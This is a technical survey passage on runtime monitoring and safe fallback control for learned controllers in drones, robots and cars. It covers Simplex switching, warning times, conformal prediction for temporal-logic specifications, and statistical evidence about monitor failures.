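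A switching rule therefore has to account for more than the specification. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) states such a rule formally. Before each control period, the decision module checks the advanced controller's proposed action. It must switch to the safe controller if that action could lead to an unsafe state during the period or an unrecoverable state at the end of it. A system that starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule stays safe.

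### How SOTER puts the rule into code

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework that builds this kind of switch into robot software. The programmer declares a module with five parts: an advanced controller, a safe controller, a period Δ, a test for whether the system could soon leave the safe region, and a test for whether it is safe enough to hand control back. A compiler then generates the decision module, which runs once every Δ and applies these rules:

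- If the advanced controller is in charge and some sequence of actions could take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the system is in a smaller, "safer" region, switch back.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

In the example code for a drone, the advanced controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe controller every 60 and the decision module every 150. The module looks two of its periods ahead, or 300 milliseconds. If it looked only 150 milliseconds ahead and the drone could leave the safe region in 160, the module would do nothing. At its next check only 10 milliseconds would remain, which may be too short for the safe controller to run even once. With the longer look-ahead, the module switches to the safe controller at the first check.

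Desai and colleagues prove that the system always stays in the safe region if the module meets certain conditions. Both controllers must run at least once every Δ and send the same kinds of command. If the system starts anywhere in the safe region, the safe controller must keep it there. The system must also be unable to get from the safer region to outside the safe region within 2Δ, whatever the controller does. The proof requires knowing only which actions the advanced controller can output, so that controller can be a neural network.

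Desai and colleagues tested a drone that patrolled a simulated city for 104 hours. The safe controllers took over 109 times, avoiding a potential failure each time, and the advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. But the drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the operating system didn't run the safe controller soon enough after the decision module had correctly switched to it. If these crashes are additional to the 109 successful takeovers, about a quarter of the necessary takeovers failed. They believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes.

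The proof also assumes accurate estimates of the drone's state and a model of how it moves. TaxiNet has no such estimate of the aircraft's position. A learned monitor can replace the look-ahead test, but the system then loses the guarantee because the monitor may miss a violation.

### Handing back without rapid switching

A system that switches back as soon as the estimated risk drops below the alarm threshold can alternate rapidly between controllers. With a threshold of 0.30 and successive estimates of 0.31, 0.29, 0.32 and 0.28, it would change controllers at every step. If it switched back only below 0.15, it would change controllers just once, at 0.31. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

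SOTER's battery module has a very wide gap between its takeover and return thresholds. Its safe controller lands the drone when the charge might not be enough to land after another 2Δ of the most power-hungry flying. If landing takes at most 12% of a full charge and 2Δ of such flying uses 1%, the controller takes over below 13%. The drone returns to its mission only above 85%.

A minimum dwell time is another way to prevent rapid switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to ensure that the system has stabilised under the safe controller before the advanced one returns. This matters because switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable.

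Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use the robot's state instead of a fixed waiting time to decide when the safe controller hands back control. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of a path. The safe controller hands back control once the robot's position and heading errors fall within a small region around the path, where stability theory guarantees that this controller will bring the robot back to the path. They also tried shrinking this region by 10% or 20% to add hysteresis, but this made no systematic difference in simulation. The safe controller can recover the robot from much larger errors than those at which it hands back control, so the gap was already wide.

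Engineers also have to consider which controller a learned monitor's risk estimate assumes is driving. The decision to return control to the advanced controller requires an estimate of the risk if that controller resumes. A car that has braked to a standstill in front of an obstacle is in little danger as long as the safe controller holds it there, but if the system returns control for that reason, the advanced controller may drive at the obstacle again.

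### How early a warning must come

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 20 / 6 = 3.3 seconds and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33 metres to stop. If the monitor, the switch and the brakes add a total delay of half a second, the car needs 3.8 seconds and 43 metres. This delay includes any time the monitor waits before raising an alarm. The second TaxiNet monitor, for example, raises an alarm only after ten steps on skid marks.

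A safe controller that must stop the car before the predicted violation therefore needs a warning at least 3.8 seconds ahead. If the car would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle at full speed, though, a warning 43 / 20 = 2.2 seconds before the impact is enough, because braking also delays the car's arrival. But if the advanced controller is already braking too weakly, the car would take longer to reach the obstacle, and the warning time needed before the crash can approach 3.8 seconds.

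EvoEye's median warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the crash, but many warnings could still have been too late. If ten crashes had warnings 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 4.1, 4.3, 5, 5, 6 and 7 seconds ahead, the median would be 4.2 seconds, yet four warnings would come less than 3.8 seconds before the crash. At the intersection, EvoEye's median was 2.8 seconds, so at least half of the warnings would be too late by the 3.8-second standard, although a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs only 1.7 seconds, plus the delay, to stop. A more useful figure would be the share of crashes in which the warning came early enough for the car's actual speed and surroundings.

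EvoEye's labels cover only the last three seconds before a crash, so an alarm 3.8 seconds ahead counts as an error during training, even though a car travelling at 20 metres per second may need that much warning.

Jäger and colleagues measured how the outcome depends on the look-ahead. Their decision module predicts where the robot will be after a given time and switches if the safe controller could not recover it from there. In a simulation that used the same equations as the decision module, a look-ahead of 0.05 seconds kept the robot within 1 metre of the path in all 4,000 runs, despite deliberately injected steering faults. The real robot needed much more. Adding up the published results for its circular test tracks gives:

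| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the real robot took longer to recover. Engineers should therefore measure the safe controller's recovery time in realistic conditions before choosing a prediction horizon.

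### Choosing among several learned controllers

Stopping or slowing down after every alarm is wasteful if another learned controller could handle the situation. The monitor of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues therefore checks all the learned controllers before it falls back on the safe one. They call the current conditions the context, which for lane keeping consists of the weather, the time of day, the distance to the car ahead and whether the car is at an intersection.

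The monitor has a separate logistic regression for each controller, so the same context can give each of them a different weighted sum and a different risk of violation. In an invented example, the sum for controller A is −3 on a dry road and 0 in rain, and the sum for controller B is −2 on a dry road and −1.5 in rain. The predicted risks are then:

| | Dry road | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 5% | 50% |
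| Controller B | 12% | 18% |

The monitor uses A on the dry road and B in the rain. If the engineers tolerate a risk of at most 15%, the monitor switches to the safe controller in the rain, because even B's risk exceeds that limit. Each choice takes about 5 microseconds.

#### Learning which controller to trust

To learn the weights, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat the task as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options in varying conditions and observes only the result of that option. Each round has four steps:

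1. Pick a context and a controller.
2. Simulate the car in that context with that controller.
3. Record whether the run violated the specification.
4. Update the controller's weights so that they make the recorded results as probable as possible.

In step 1, the learner picks the pair about which it is most uncertain. It is more uncertain about a controller in a given context if few of that controller's previous runs took place in similar contexts. In the simplest case, with a single context, *n* runs and an estimated risk *p*, the measure of uncertainty is 1 / √(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)). At an estimated risk of 50%, it is 1 after 4 runs and 0.2 after 100, so the learner would turn to another controller. In practice, the researchers draw many contexts from a Scenic program, pick the most uncertain pair among them, and update the weights after every 25 runs.

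A small test used four controllers, each trained in one kind of context. After about 200 rounds, the share of runs that met the specification levelled off at around 80%. The monitor learned to recognise clear noon and clear sunset, but it often confused heavy rain at noon with heavy rain at sunset. This did little harm because the two controllers for those conditions performed almost equally well.

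#### What the regret bound means

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on the monitor's regret, which compares its choice with the best available one:

regret = max over all contexts of [risk with the chosen controller − risk with the best controller]

If the best controller fails in 40% of runs in some context and the monitor chooses one that fails in 43%, the regret is at least 3 percentage points. A regret of zero means only that no better choice was available, so the car may still be unsafe.

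After *T* rounds, the regret is with high probability at most a constant times log(*T*) / √*T*. Increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to 100,000 makes this expression about six times smaller. The constant grows with the number of controllers and context features. It is also larger when some risks are close to 0 or 1, so the bound is looser for controllers that rarely fail. If the lowest risk is 1% rather than 50%, this factor alone makes the bound about five times looser. The paper gives no numerical value of the bound for its experiments, so the result describes how the monitor improves with more rounds but not how good it is after 1,000.

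Besides the logistic formula, the proof assumes that the weights and contexts are bounded and that the learner always picks the most uncertain pair. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggest that a neural network could first convert the context into better features, which would make the logistic assumption less restrictive. Each learning run uses a single controller, so the bound doesn't cover switching controllers mid-run.

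#### The two driving experiments

In the lane-keeping experiment, a run failed if the car was outside its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. The 140 contexts combined 14 settings of weather and time, two types of road and five ranges of distance. The traffic experiment also included pedestrians, which raised the number of contexts to 700, and it also counted collisions as failures. The researchers tested each method in 500 simulations.

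The monitor was compared with two ways of blending the outputs of all 15 controllers. A weighted average gives more influence to controllers with smaller errors on a common data set. A mixture of experts uses a neural network to adjust each controller's influence to the context.

The results depended on how specialised the controllers were:

- **Specialists in familiar contexts.** The weighted average failed in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the traffic runs. The monitor improved on its share of safe runs by around 30% without using the safe controller, presumably meaning percentage points.
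- **Specialists in all contexts, including unfamiliar ones.** Every method failed in more than half of the runs if the safe controller wasn't available. The mixture of experts was slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping and equally good in traffic. Once the monitor could use the safe controller, with a false alarm rate of 5%, it did better than the mixture of experts.
- **Generalists trained in all contexts.** For lane keeping, the weighted average was slightly better than the monitor without the safe controller. The monitor overtook it slightly when the researchers tolerated a false alarm rate of at least 10%. In traffic, the monitor did better than both blending methods after the researchers had trained the controllers on more data.

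Choosing a controller by context helps mainly when the controllers have different strengths. With generalist controllers, using 15 instead of one raised the share of safe lane-keeping runs by only 3%. But the monitor assigned higher confidence to the best of the 15, so at the same threshold it made far fewer unnecessary switches to the safe controller.

Targeted learning runs also reduced unnecessary switches. In the traffic experiment, a neural monitor that had learned from random runs produced more safe runs than the logistic monitor, but only at a threshold where its false alarm rate was about 47% and the logistic monitor's was still zero. The neural monitor produced more safe runs largely because it switched to the safe controller so often.

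### How the monitor changes the system

Although each learning run used one controller, the monitor could switch controllers during the tests. In one published example, the car started with controller 9, switched to controller 5 at an intersection, briefly returned to 9 and then changed to 10, all within 300 steps. After each switch, the new controller had to continue from the position and speed that the previous one had produced. Its learning runs may never have included such a state, so the monitor's risk estimate may not apply. The monitor also has no minimum time between switches, because its choice depends only on the current context.

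The problem also arises when a system has only one learned controller. Suppose the monitor was trained on runs in which a car drives without interruption. After a takeover, the car is moving slowly close to an obstacle, which almost never happened in the training runs. The monitor's estimate is therefore least reliable when the system has to decide whether to return control to the learned controller.

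Jäger and colleagues saw such an effect on their real robot. Some of their setups used two safe controllers, one slower but able to recover from larger errors, and the other faster. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, neither controller caused a violation on its own, and all three violations happened in the setups that used both. They came after a direct switch to the faster controller while the robot was still recovering.

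Engineers can add runs recorded with the monitor active to the training data, but the usual labelling can be wrong for these runs. If the safe controller prevents a crash, the run contains no violation, so the usual labelling would mark the moment before the takeover as safe. A monitor trained on this label learns to ignore the danger it had detected. The label should describe what would have happened without the takeover, which engineers can find out by continuing the simulation from that moment with the original controller.

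### Replaying scenarios with and without the monitor

The same idea can show whether a monitor does more good than harm. Torfah and colleagues propose evaluating the system with and without the monitor to find its false and missed alarms. Engineers can run every scenario twice, with the same starting conditions and the same random events, and compare the outcomes. Here is an invented result for 1,000 scenarios:

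| | No crash with the monitor | Crash with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without the monitor | 80 | 20 |
| No crash without the monitor | 885 | 15 |

The monitor prevented 80 crashes, failed to prevent 20 and caused 15, for example by making the car brake sharply in front of a lorry. The overall crash rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, but engineers can't see the 15 new crashes from that rate alone. To count needless interventions, they look at the 900 scenarios that had no crash in the unmonitored run. If the safe controller took over in 180 of them, 165 takeovers were merely unnecessary and 15 were harmful.

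Separate sets of runs with and without the monitor can't show how often it prevents a crash and how often it causes one. In Cluitmans's road scenario, the crash rate was 35.9 percentage points lower with the monitor. That figure is the share of runs in which the monitor prevented a crash minus the share in which it caused one, and the published rates aren't enough to work out either share.

The two runs must differ only because of the takeover. Giving each vehicle its own sequence of random numbers avoids the problem in Cluitmans's simulator, where a stopped car changed every later event. The other drivers should still react to the monitored car, because a following car on a recorded path could drive into it. If the monitor raises no alarm, the two runs should be identical, which is a simple way to check that the replay works.

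Some simulators can't reproduce a run exactly, and a comparison of one run with the takeover and one without may also depend on luck. When the simulator can save its state at the moment of the alarm, engineers can continue from there many times with each controller. If 12 of 20 continuations crash without the takeover and 1 of 20 crashes with it, the takeover reduces the estimated crash risk from 60% to 5%. With only one pair of runs, engineers might have seen no crash either way and concluded that the takeover was needless.

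### When the safe controller is not enough

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) compares several monitors under the same traffic and faults. It studies commands that are safe at the moment but make the mission fail because the car skips a required checkpoint, enters a restricted area or runs out of fuel. The paper's own monitor predicts the effect of each command several steps ahead. If it predicts a crash or a failed mission, it rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

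Over 108 simulated journeys per method, they report:

| Method | Successful missions | Fallbacks per journey |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 30.3 |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor without prediction intervened most often among these methods but brought no benefit, because it usually detected the problem after the mission was in trouble. Earlier warnings improved the outcome and reduced the number of interventions. A monitor that predicted one step ahead led to success in 52% of journeys, with 16.8 fallbacks per journey, while one that predicted four steps ahead led to success in 72%, with 5.2 fallbacks. Predicting six or eight steps ahead raised the success rate only to 73%.

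Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor rejected good commands on journeys without faults. The rate ranged from 1% to 11% and did not steadily rise or fall as the horizon grew. These figures are weak evidence because the published averages could all have come from just six journeys per horizon.

Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 journeys that had failed despite the predictive monitor. The fallback controller had taken over in all 30 but could not save the mission, and 24 of the failures involved driving safety, not only the mission's goals. They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback controller rather than the detection of faults. This is plausible, but detection was late or absent in 9 of the 30 cases, and even a good controller can't recover if it takes over too late. Replaying the failed journeys with an earlier takeover would separate the two causes, because if the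 car still failed, the engineers would need a better fallback controller rather than a better monitor.

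## What tests in simulation can prove

Replaying a scenario with and without the monitor shows what the monitor did in that scenario. Engineers can also use statistics to estimate how often the monitor will fail in runs they haven't simulated, provided those runs come from the same scenario program.

### What to measure on held-out runs

Engineers test the monitor on held-out runs, which they didn't use to train it, refine it or set its alarm threshold. Splitting the data by run rather than by frame isn't always strict enough. If engineers continued one simulation twenty times from a saved state, or repeated a scenario with different random numbers, those runs resemble one another, so they belong on the same side of the split. Holding out a whole scenario, such as one of three intersections, is a harder test and shows how the monitor performs in a situation it wasn't trained on.

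Suppose engineers test a monitor on 1,000 runs of 36 seconds each, or ten hours in total, and record its alarms without acting on them. Fifty runs contain a violation. The monitor warns early enough for the safe controller to act in 44 of these, too late in four and not at all in two. A late alarm doesn't prevent the violation, so the monitor fails in six of the 50 runs, or 12%, although only the two without an alarm are missed alarms in the strict sense. Engineers should report the spread of warning times as well as the median.

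The 950 safe runs last 9.5 hours. If they contain 38 false alarms, the rate is four an hour. An alarm that lasts three seconds counts once, although it covers 60 frames at 20 frames a second. The hourly rate is more useful than a percentage of frames because it shows how often the safe controller would take over unnecessarily.

A monitor that outputs a risk estimate also needs a calibration check. It is well calibrated if, for example, a violation follows 20% of the windows to which it gives a risk of 20%. To check this, engineers group the test windows by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with what happened. Here is an invented result:

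| Predicted risk | Windows | Average prediction | Followed by a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 9,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 10–50% | 800 | 25% | 15% |
| Over 50% | 200 | 80% | 45% |

The average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by group size, is only 1.5 percentage points, but it is 35 points in the group with the highest risk, where the decision to switch matters most. Overestimates like these are typical of a monitor whose engineers added failures to the training data without correcting for them. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a monitor that always outputs 3.9%, the overall share of dangerous windows in this table, is perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing dangerous windows from safe ones.

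### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Suppose a violation follows in 0.1% of cases. The monitor recognises 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 lead to a violation and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

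Even if the monitor recognised every violation, the share of its alarms that are true would rise only to 2.0%. Reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would instead raise it to 49%. On a test set in which half the cases are dangerous, 95% of the original monitor's alarms would be true. Engineers therefore need to calculate this share for the violation rate they expect in operation.

Even with about 53 false alarms for every true one, the monitor is worth using if missing a violation is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be the case if the safe controller only slows the aircraft for a few seconds, but it is less likely if the controller stops the aircraft on an active runway.

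### How many runs it takes to show that misses are rare

If the monitor misses a violation in a share *p* of all runs, the probability of *n* independent runs without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, engineers need enough runs that a monitor with *p* = 0.1% would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

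A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs. Both figures are far below the 1.8 million runs that Hoeffding's inequality would require for a margin of 0.1 percentage points. The inequality requires more runs because it also covers error rates near 50%, which are much harder to measure precisely.

However, 2,995 runs without a miss may prove very little. If violations occur in only 0.1% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses a violation in only 0.1% of runs. It would have a 5% chance of passing this test, because that is the chance that no violation occurs in 2,995 runs. Passing therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor is better than no monitor.

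Engineers learn more from the share of violations that the monitor misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, they need 59 violations without a miss, because a monitor that missed 5% would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. At one violation per 1,000 runs, that takes about 59,000 runs, or 20 days of simulated time if each run lasts 30 seconds. To show that the share is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 violations without a miss, which takes about three million runs. An active sampler can find violations faster, but engineers then have to weight the runs, and the simple formula no longer applies.

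### Conformal prediction with 99 runs

The tests above measure how often a finished monitor is wrong. Conformal prediction, which Bortolussi and colleagues used to reject unreliable predictions, can also add a safety margin to a monitor's predictions. The size of the margin depends on how wrong earlier predictions were. For a monitor that predicts robustness values, it works like this:

1. Train a predictor that receives the first part of a run and predicts the rest. Calculate the robustness value of the predicted run.
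2. Simulate 99 new runs for calibration. For each one, subtract the actual robustness value from the predicted one. This score is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Call it *C*.
4. In operation, subtract *C* from each predicted robustness value. The result is a lower bound on the actual value. Raise an alarm if the bound is not positive.

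Suppose *C* is 0.6 metres. If the predictor estimates that the aircraft will stay 0.9 metres inside the limit, the lower bound is 0.3 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. If it estimates a margin of 0.4 metres, the lower bound is −0.2 metres and the monitor raises an alarm.

The 95% guarantee follows from the order of the scores. The new run has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If all 100 runs come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th of the calibration scores is therefore at least 95%. In general, with *K* calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, engineers take the score at position

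(*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

95% coverage requires at least 19 runs. With 18, the formula gives position 19, but there are only 18 values, so there is no finite bound.

The bound holds at the stated rate for any predictor, but a bad predictor produces a large *C* and many false alarms.

### Predicting violations of temporal-logic specifications

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* applies these steps to signal temporal logic (STL), which is closely related to the metric temporal logic used for TaxiNet. In its first example, a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvres to avoid hitting the ground, and the monitor predicts whether the aircraft will fall below 750 metres within the next two seconds. The researchers used 1,520 runs to train a neural network that predicts the altitude, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The lower bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to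 the intended 95%.

In the second example, two neural-network controllers steer a car through a long left turn in CARLA. One specification limits the car's distance from the lane centre. The other requires the car to return towards the centre within five seconds of a larger deviation, and to stay there for five more. With 200 calibration runs per controller, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller under the first specification, and in 98 and 92 under the second. The same trajectory predictor served both specifications, so engineers can change a rule by recalculating only the scores, without training a new network.

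The researchers also report that, in 98% to 100% of test runs, the specification held if the monitor predicted that it would. This figure includes every run in which the monitor made no such prediction, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate. A monitor that constantly raised alarms would score 100%.

This direct method gives a single number for the whole specification, so it doesn't show which part might be violated, or when. An indirect method puts a margin around the predicted state at each future time step and calculates the worst robustness value within these margins. Engineers can then see which part is at risk and at what time. But all the margins have to hold at once, so the method divides the permitted failure probability among the time steps. For the F-16, that means 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The CARLA example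 had far fewer, so the researchers tested only the direct method there.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) scale the errors at each time step by the largest error found at that step in separate runs, then use the largest scaled error in each run as its score. Each run has only one score, so they don't need to divide the probability, and 19 runs are again enough for 95% coverage.

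### What the 95% does not cover

The guarantee is an average over all the random outcomes, including which calibration runs were chosen. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true coverage may be higher or lower than 95%. In nine out of ten cases it lies between about 91% and 98%. With 5,680 runs, as for the F-16, that range narrows to within about half a percentage point of 95%.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of taxiing runs take place in conditions where the bound holds 98% of the time, and the other 10% take place on clear afternoons, when it holds only 68% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, which matches the guarantee, but the bound fails in almost a third of clear-afternoon runs. Engineers can calibrate separately for clear afternoons, which gives a guarantee for that group as a whole but requires enough runs from it. Zhao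 and colleagues suggest widening the margin when a second model predicts a large error. This can make the margins fit individual situations better, but the guarantee is still an average.

The guarantee also applies only to one prediction at a fixed time. In the F-16 test, the monitor predicted once per run, at step 230. A monitor that makes 20 predictions a second has many chances to be wrong, so the probability that all its bounds hold throughout a run may be far below 95%. Engineers can extend the guarantee to the whole run by using the largest error at any prediction time as the run's score, but this makes the margin larger.

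Rare violations cause the most serious problem. The monitor misses a violation only when the bound fails, so 95% coverage limits misses to 5% of all runs. If only 0.1% of runs contain a violation, the monitor could miss every one and still meet the guarantee. To limit misses to 5% of those violations, engineers would have to set δ to 0.005%, which requires 19,999 calibration runs.

Engineers can also calibrate a monitor on violations alone. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* mentions earlier work that guaranteed a monitor's rate of missed alarms. For instance, engineers could take 19 runs that end in a violation and find the highest risk estimate the monitor gave in each while there was still time to act. If they set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these 19 values, the monitor will miss at most 1 in 20 new violations on average. However, if 0.1% of ordinary runs end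 in a violation, finding 19 takes about 19,000 runs.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Conformal prediction assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues relax this assumption with a method that works if engineers know an upper limit on the difference between the two distributions. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.03, an event with a probability of 2% in simulation has a probability of at most 5% in operation.

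To keep the failure probability at 5% after such a shift, engineers therefore have to aim for 2% in the simulations. With total variation distance ε, the position of the chosen score becomes

(*K* + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

With 99 calibration runs and ε = 0.03, engineers take the 98th score instead of the 95th. With ε = 0.04 they take the 99th, which is the largest. With ε = 0.05 no number of simulated runs gives a finite bound, because the shift alone could account for the whole permitted failure probability.

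In a simple test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to one recorded F-16 flight, making the noise slightly stronger in the test runs than in the 2,000 calibration runs. They estimated the distance between the calibration and test distributions at 0.142 and aimed for 80% coverage. The correction moved the chosen score from position 1,601 to 1,885. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the intended coverage only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it without the correction because their margins were wider than necessary.

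The second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, moves it past a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down. The range of starting positions was shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. This small change produced a distance of about 0.10 between the two distributions of starting positions. The scores shifted less, by an estimated 0.051 for the direct method. The correction worked by a comfortable margin at the 80% target used in this experiment, but even this one-centimetre change would have ruled out a finite bound at a 95% target.

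Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance from 800 simulated runs of each kind. Engineers preparing a system for deployment can't do the same, because they don't yet have runs from the conditions it will meet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is a tuning parameter in practice, so the guarantee depends on choosing a limit at least as large as the actual shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the direct method to specifications that also cover spatial relations, and it too requires a limit on the shift.

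### Searching for failures of the monitored system

Averages can hide a rare but dangerous combination of conditions. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. Falsification, the search for a run that violates the specification, can find such cases faster.

Torfah and colleagues note that VerifAI can falsify a system together with its monitor. The simulator runs the learned component, the monitor, the switch and the safe controller as one system, while an active sampler searches for scenarios with low robustness values. If the safe controller works, it prevents the failures that the monitor predicts early enough, so the search tends to find missed alarms, late alarms and failed takeovers. In some TaxiNet runs, for example, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers despite the first monitor.

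The score that guides the search should match the fault engineers are looking for. The robustness value of the system's specification guides the search toward violations. To find late warnings before they cause a violation, engineers can subtract the time the safe controller needs from the time the monitor gives it. A warning given 2.5 seconds ahead scores −1.3 if stopping takes 3.8 seconds. To find the least necessary alarms, engineers can look for takeovers in scenarios where the system would have stayed far inside its limits without the monitor.

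One counterexample proves that the monitored system can fail in the simulator. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that a search that finds no counterexample gives no probability of failure, because the sampler may have concentrated its runs on scenarios where the system does not fail. Engineers therefore still need an acceptance test after the search.

### Combining evidence about components

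Testing the whole system ignores what engineers already know about individual components. Any change to one component also invalidates the earlier tests, so refining the monitor means testing the whole system again, even if the brakes and the safe controller stay the same.

ScenicProver, a tool Vin and colleagues built on the scenario language Scenic, lets engineers collect evidence for each component separately. The engineers describe each component's behaviour in a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a formal proof checked by the program Lean 4, or an outside source such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

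ScenicProver attaches a probability to each contract and a confidence level to each probability. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold in the same run with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

If a monitor warns in time in at least 98% of runs and the safe controller handles at least 99.5% correctly, both work in at least 97.5% of runs. In the worst case, the two never fail in the same run, so their failure probabilities of 2% and 0.5% add up. The confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%. This multiplication assumes that the evidence for each contract was gathered independently, but the components don't have to fail independently.

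The first case study is a car with automatic emergency braking, which has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers are assumed to guarantee the radar for cars at least 1.8 metres wide and the laser for weather without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate to within 10 centimetres, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading is. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, so they didn't have to simulate those conditions, which make up 35% of the scenario distribution. They spent all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

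In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the ground. Manufacturer guarantees and proofs cover the 53% of scenarios with good satellite reception and moderate wind. The table compares both case studies with tests that cover all conditions:

| System and conditions tested | Simulated runs | Violations found | Lower bound on success | Confidence |
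|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, all conditions | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking, only unproven conditions | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, only unproven conditions | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

After 1,738 safe runs, the formula for runs without a failure gives a drone failure rate below 0.40% in the unproven conditions, with 99.9% confidence. These conditions make up 47% of all scenarios, so the overall failure rate is below 0.47 × 0.40% = 0.19%. For the braking system, the violations in the table are inaccurate distance readings, not collisions. The simulations and proofs together showed that the distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, so both hold in at least 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. Fifteen minutes of simulation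 combined with proofs gave a better bound than eight hours of testing in all conditions.

The higher bounds don't mean that either system has become safer. They depend on the manufacturer guarantees, and the published counts for the braking system give a reason to check those guarantees. In the unproven conditions, the distance was inaccurate in 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%). These conditions make up about 65% of the total, so if the distance were always accurate in the proven conditions, the rate across all conditions should be about 0.65 × 5.4% = 3.5%. The rate in the test across all conditions was 6.1%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes exceeded their guaranteed error, or the two tests differed in some other way. In either case, engineers should also simulate a sample of the conditions they believe they have proven safe.

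### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A proof made before deployment applies only while its assumptions hold, and engineers can monitor those assumptions during operation. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a separate monitor for each assumption. Each monitor outputs the probability that its assumption currently holds, and another monitor combines these probabilities into an overall confidence.

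Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety always needs three assumptions: that the vehicle started in a state the proof covers, that it moves as modelled, and that its estimates of the pipeline's position are accurate. The other assumptions depend on whether the vehicle has detected an obstacle. If it has, the proof also requires that the obstacle is real and its measured distance is accurate. If it hasn't, the only further assumption is that it hasn't overlooked one. (The paper's formula swaps the conditions about false and overlooked obstacles, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) Leaving out assumptions that don't currently matter keeps the overall confidence from being needlessly low.

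Multiplying the probabilities would be correct only if the assumptions failed independently. In murky water, a blurred sonar image can make the vehicle overlook an obstacle and misjudge a distance at the same time. Suppose two assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%:

| How the failures are related | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 90% | 90% |
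| They are independent | 81% | 99% |
| They never occur together | 80% | 100% |

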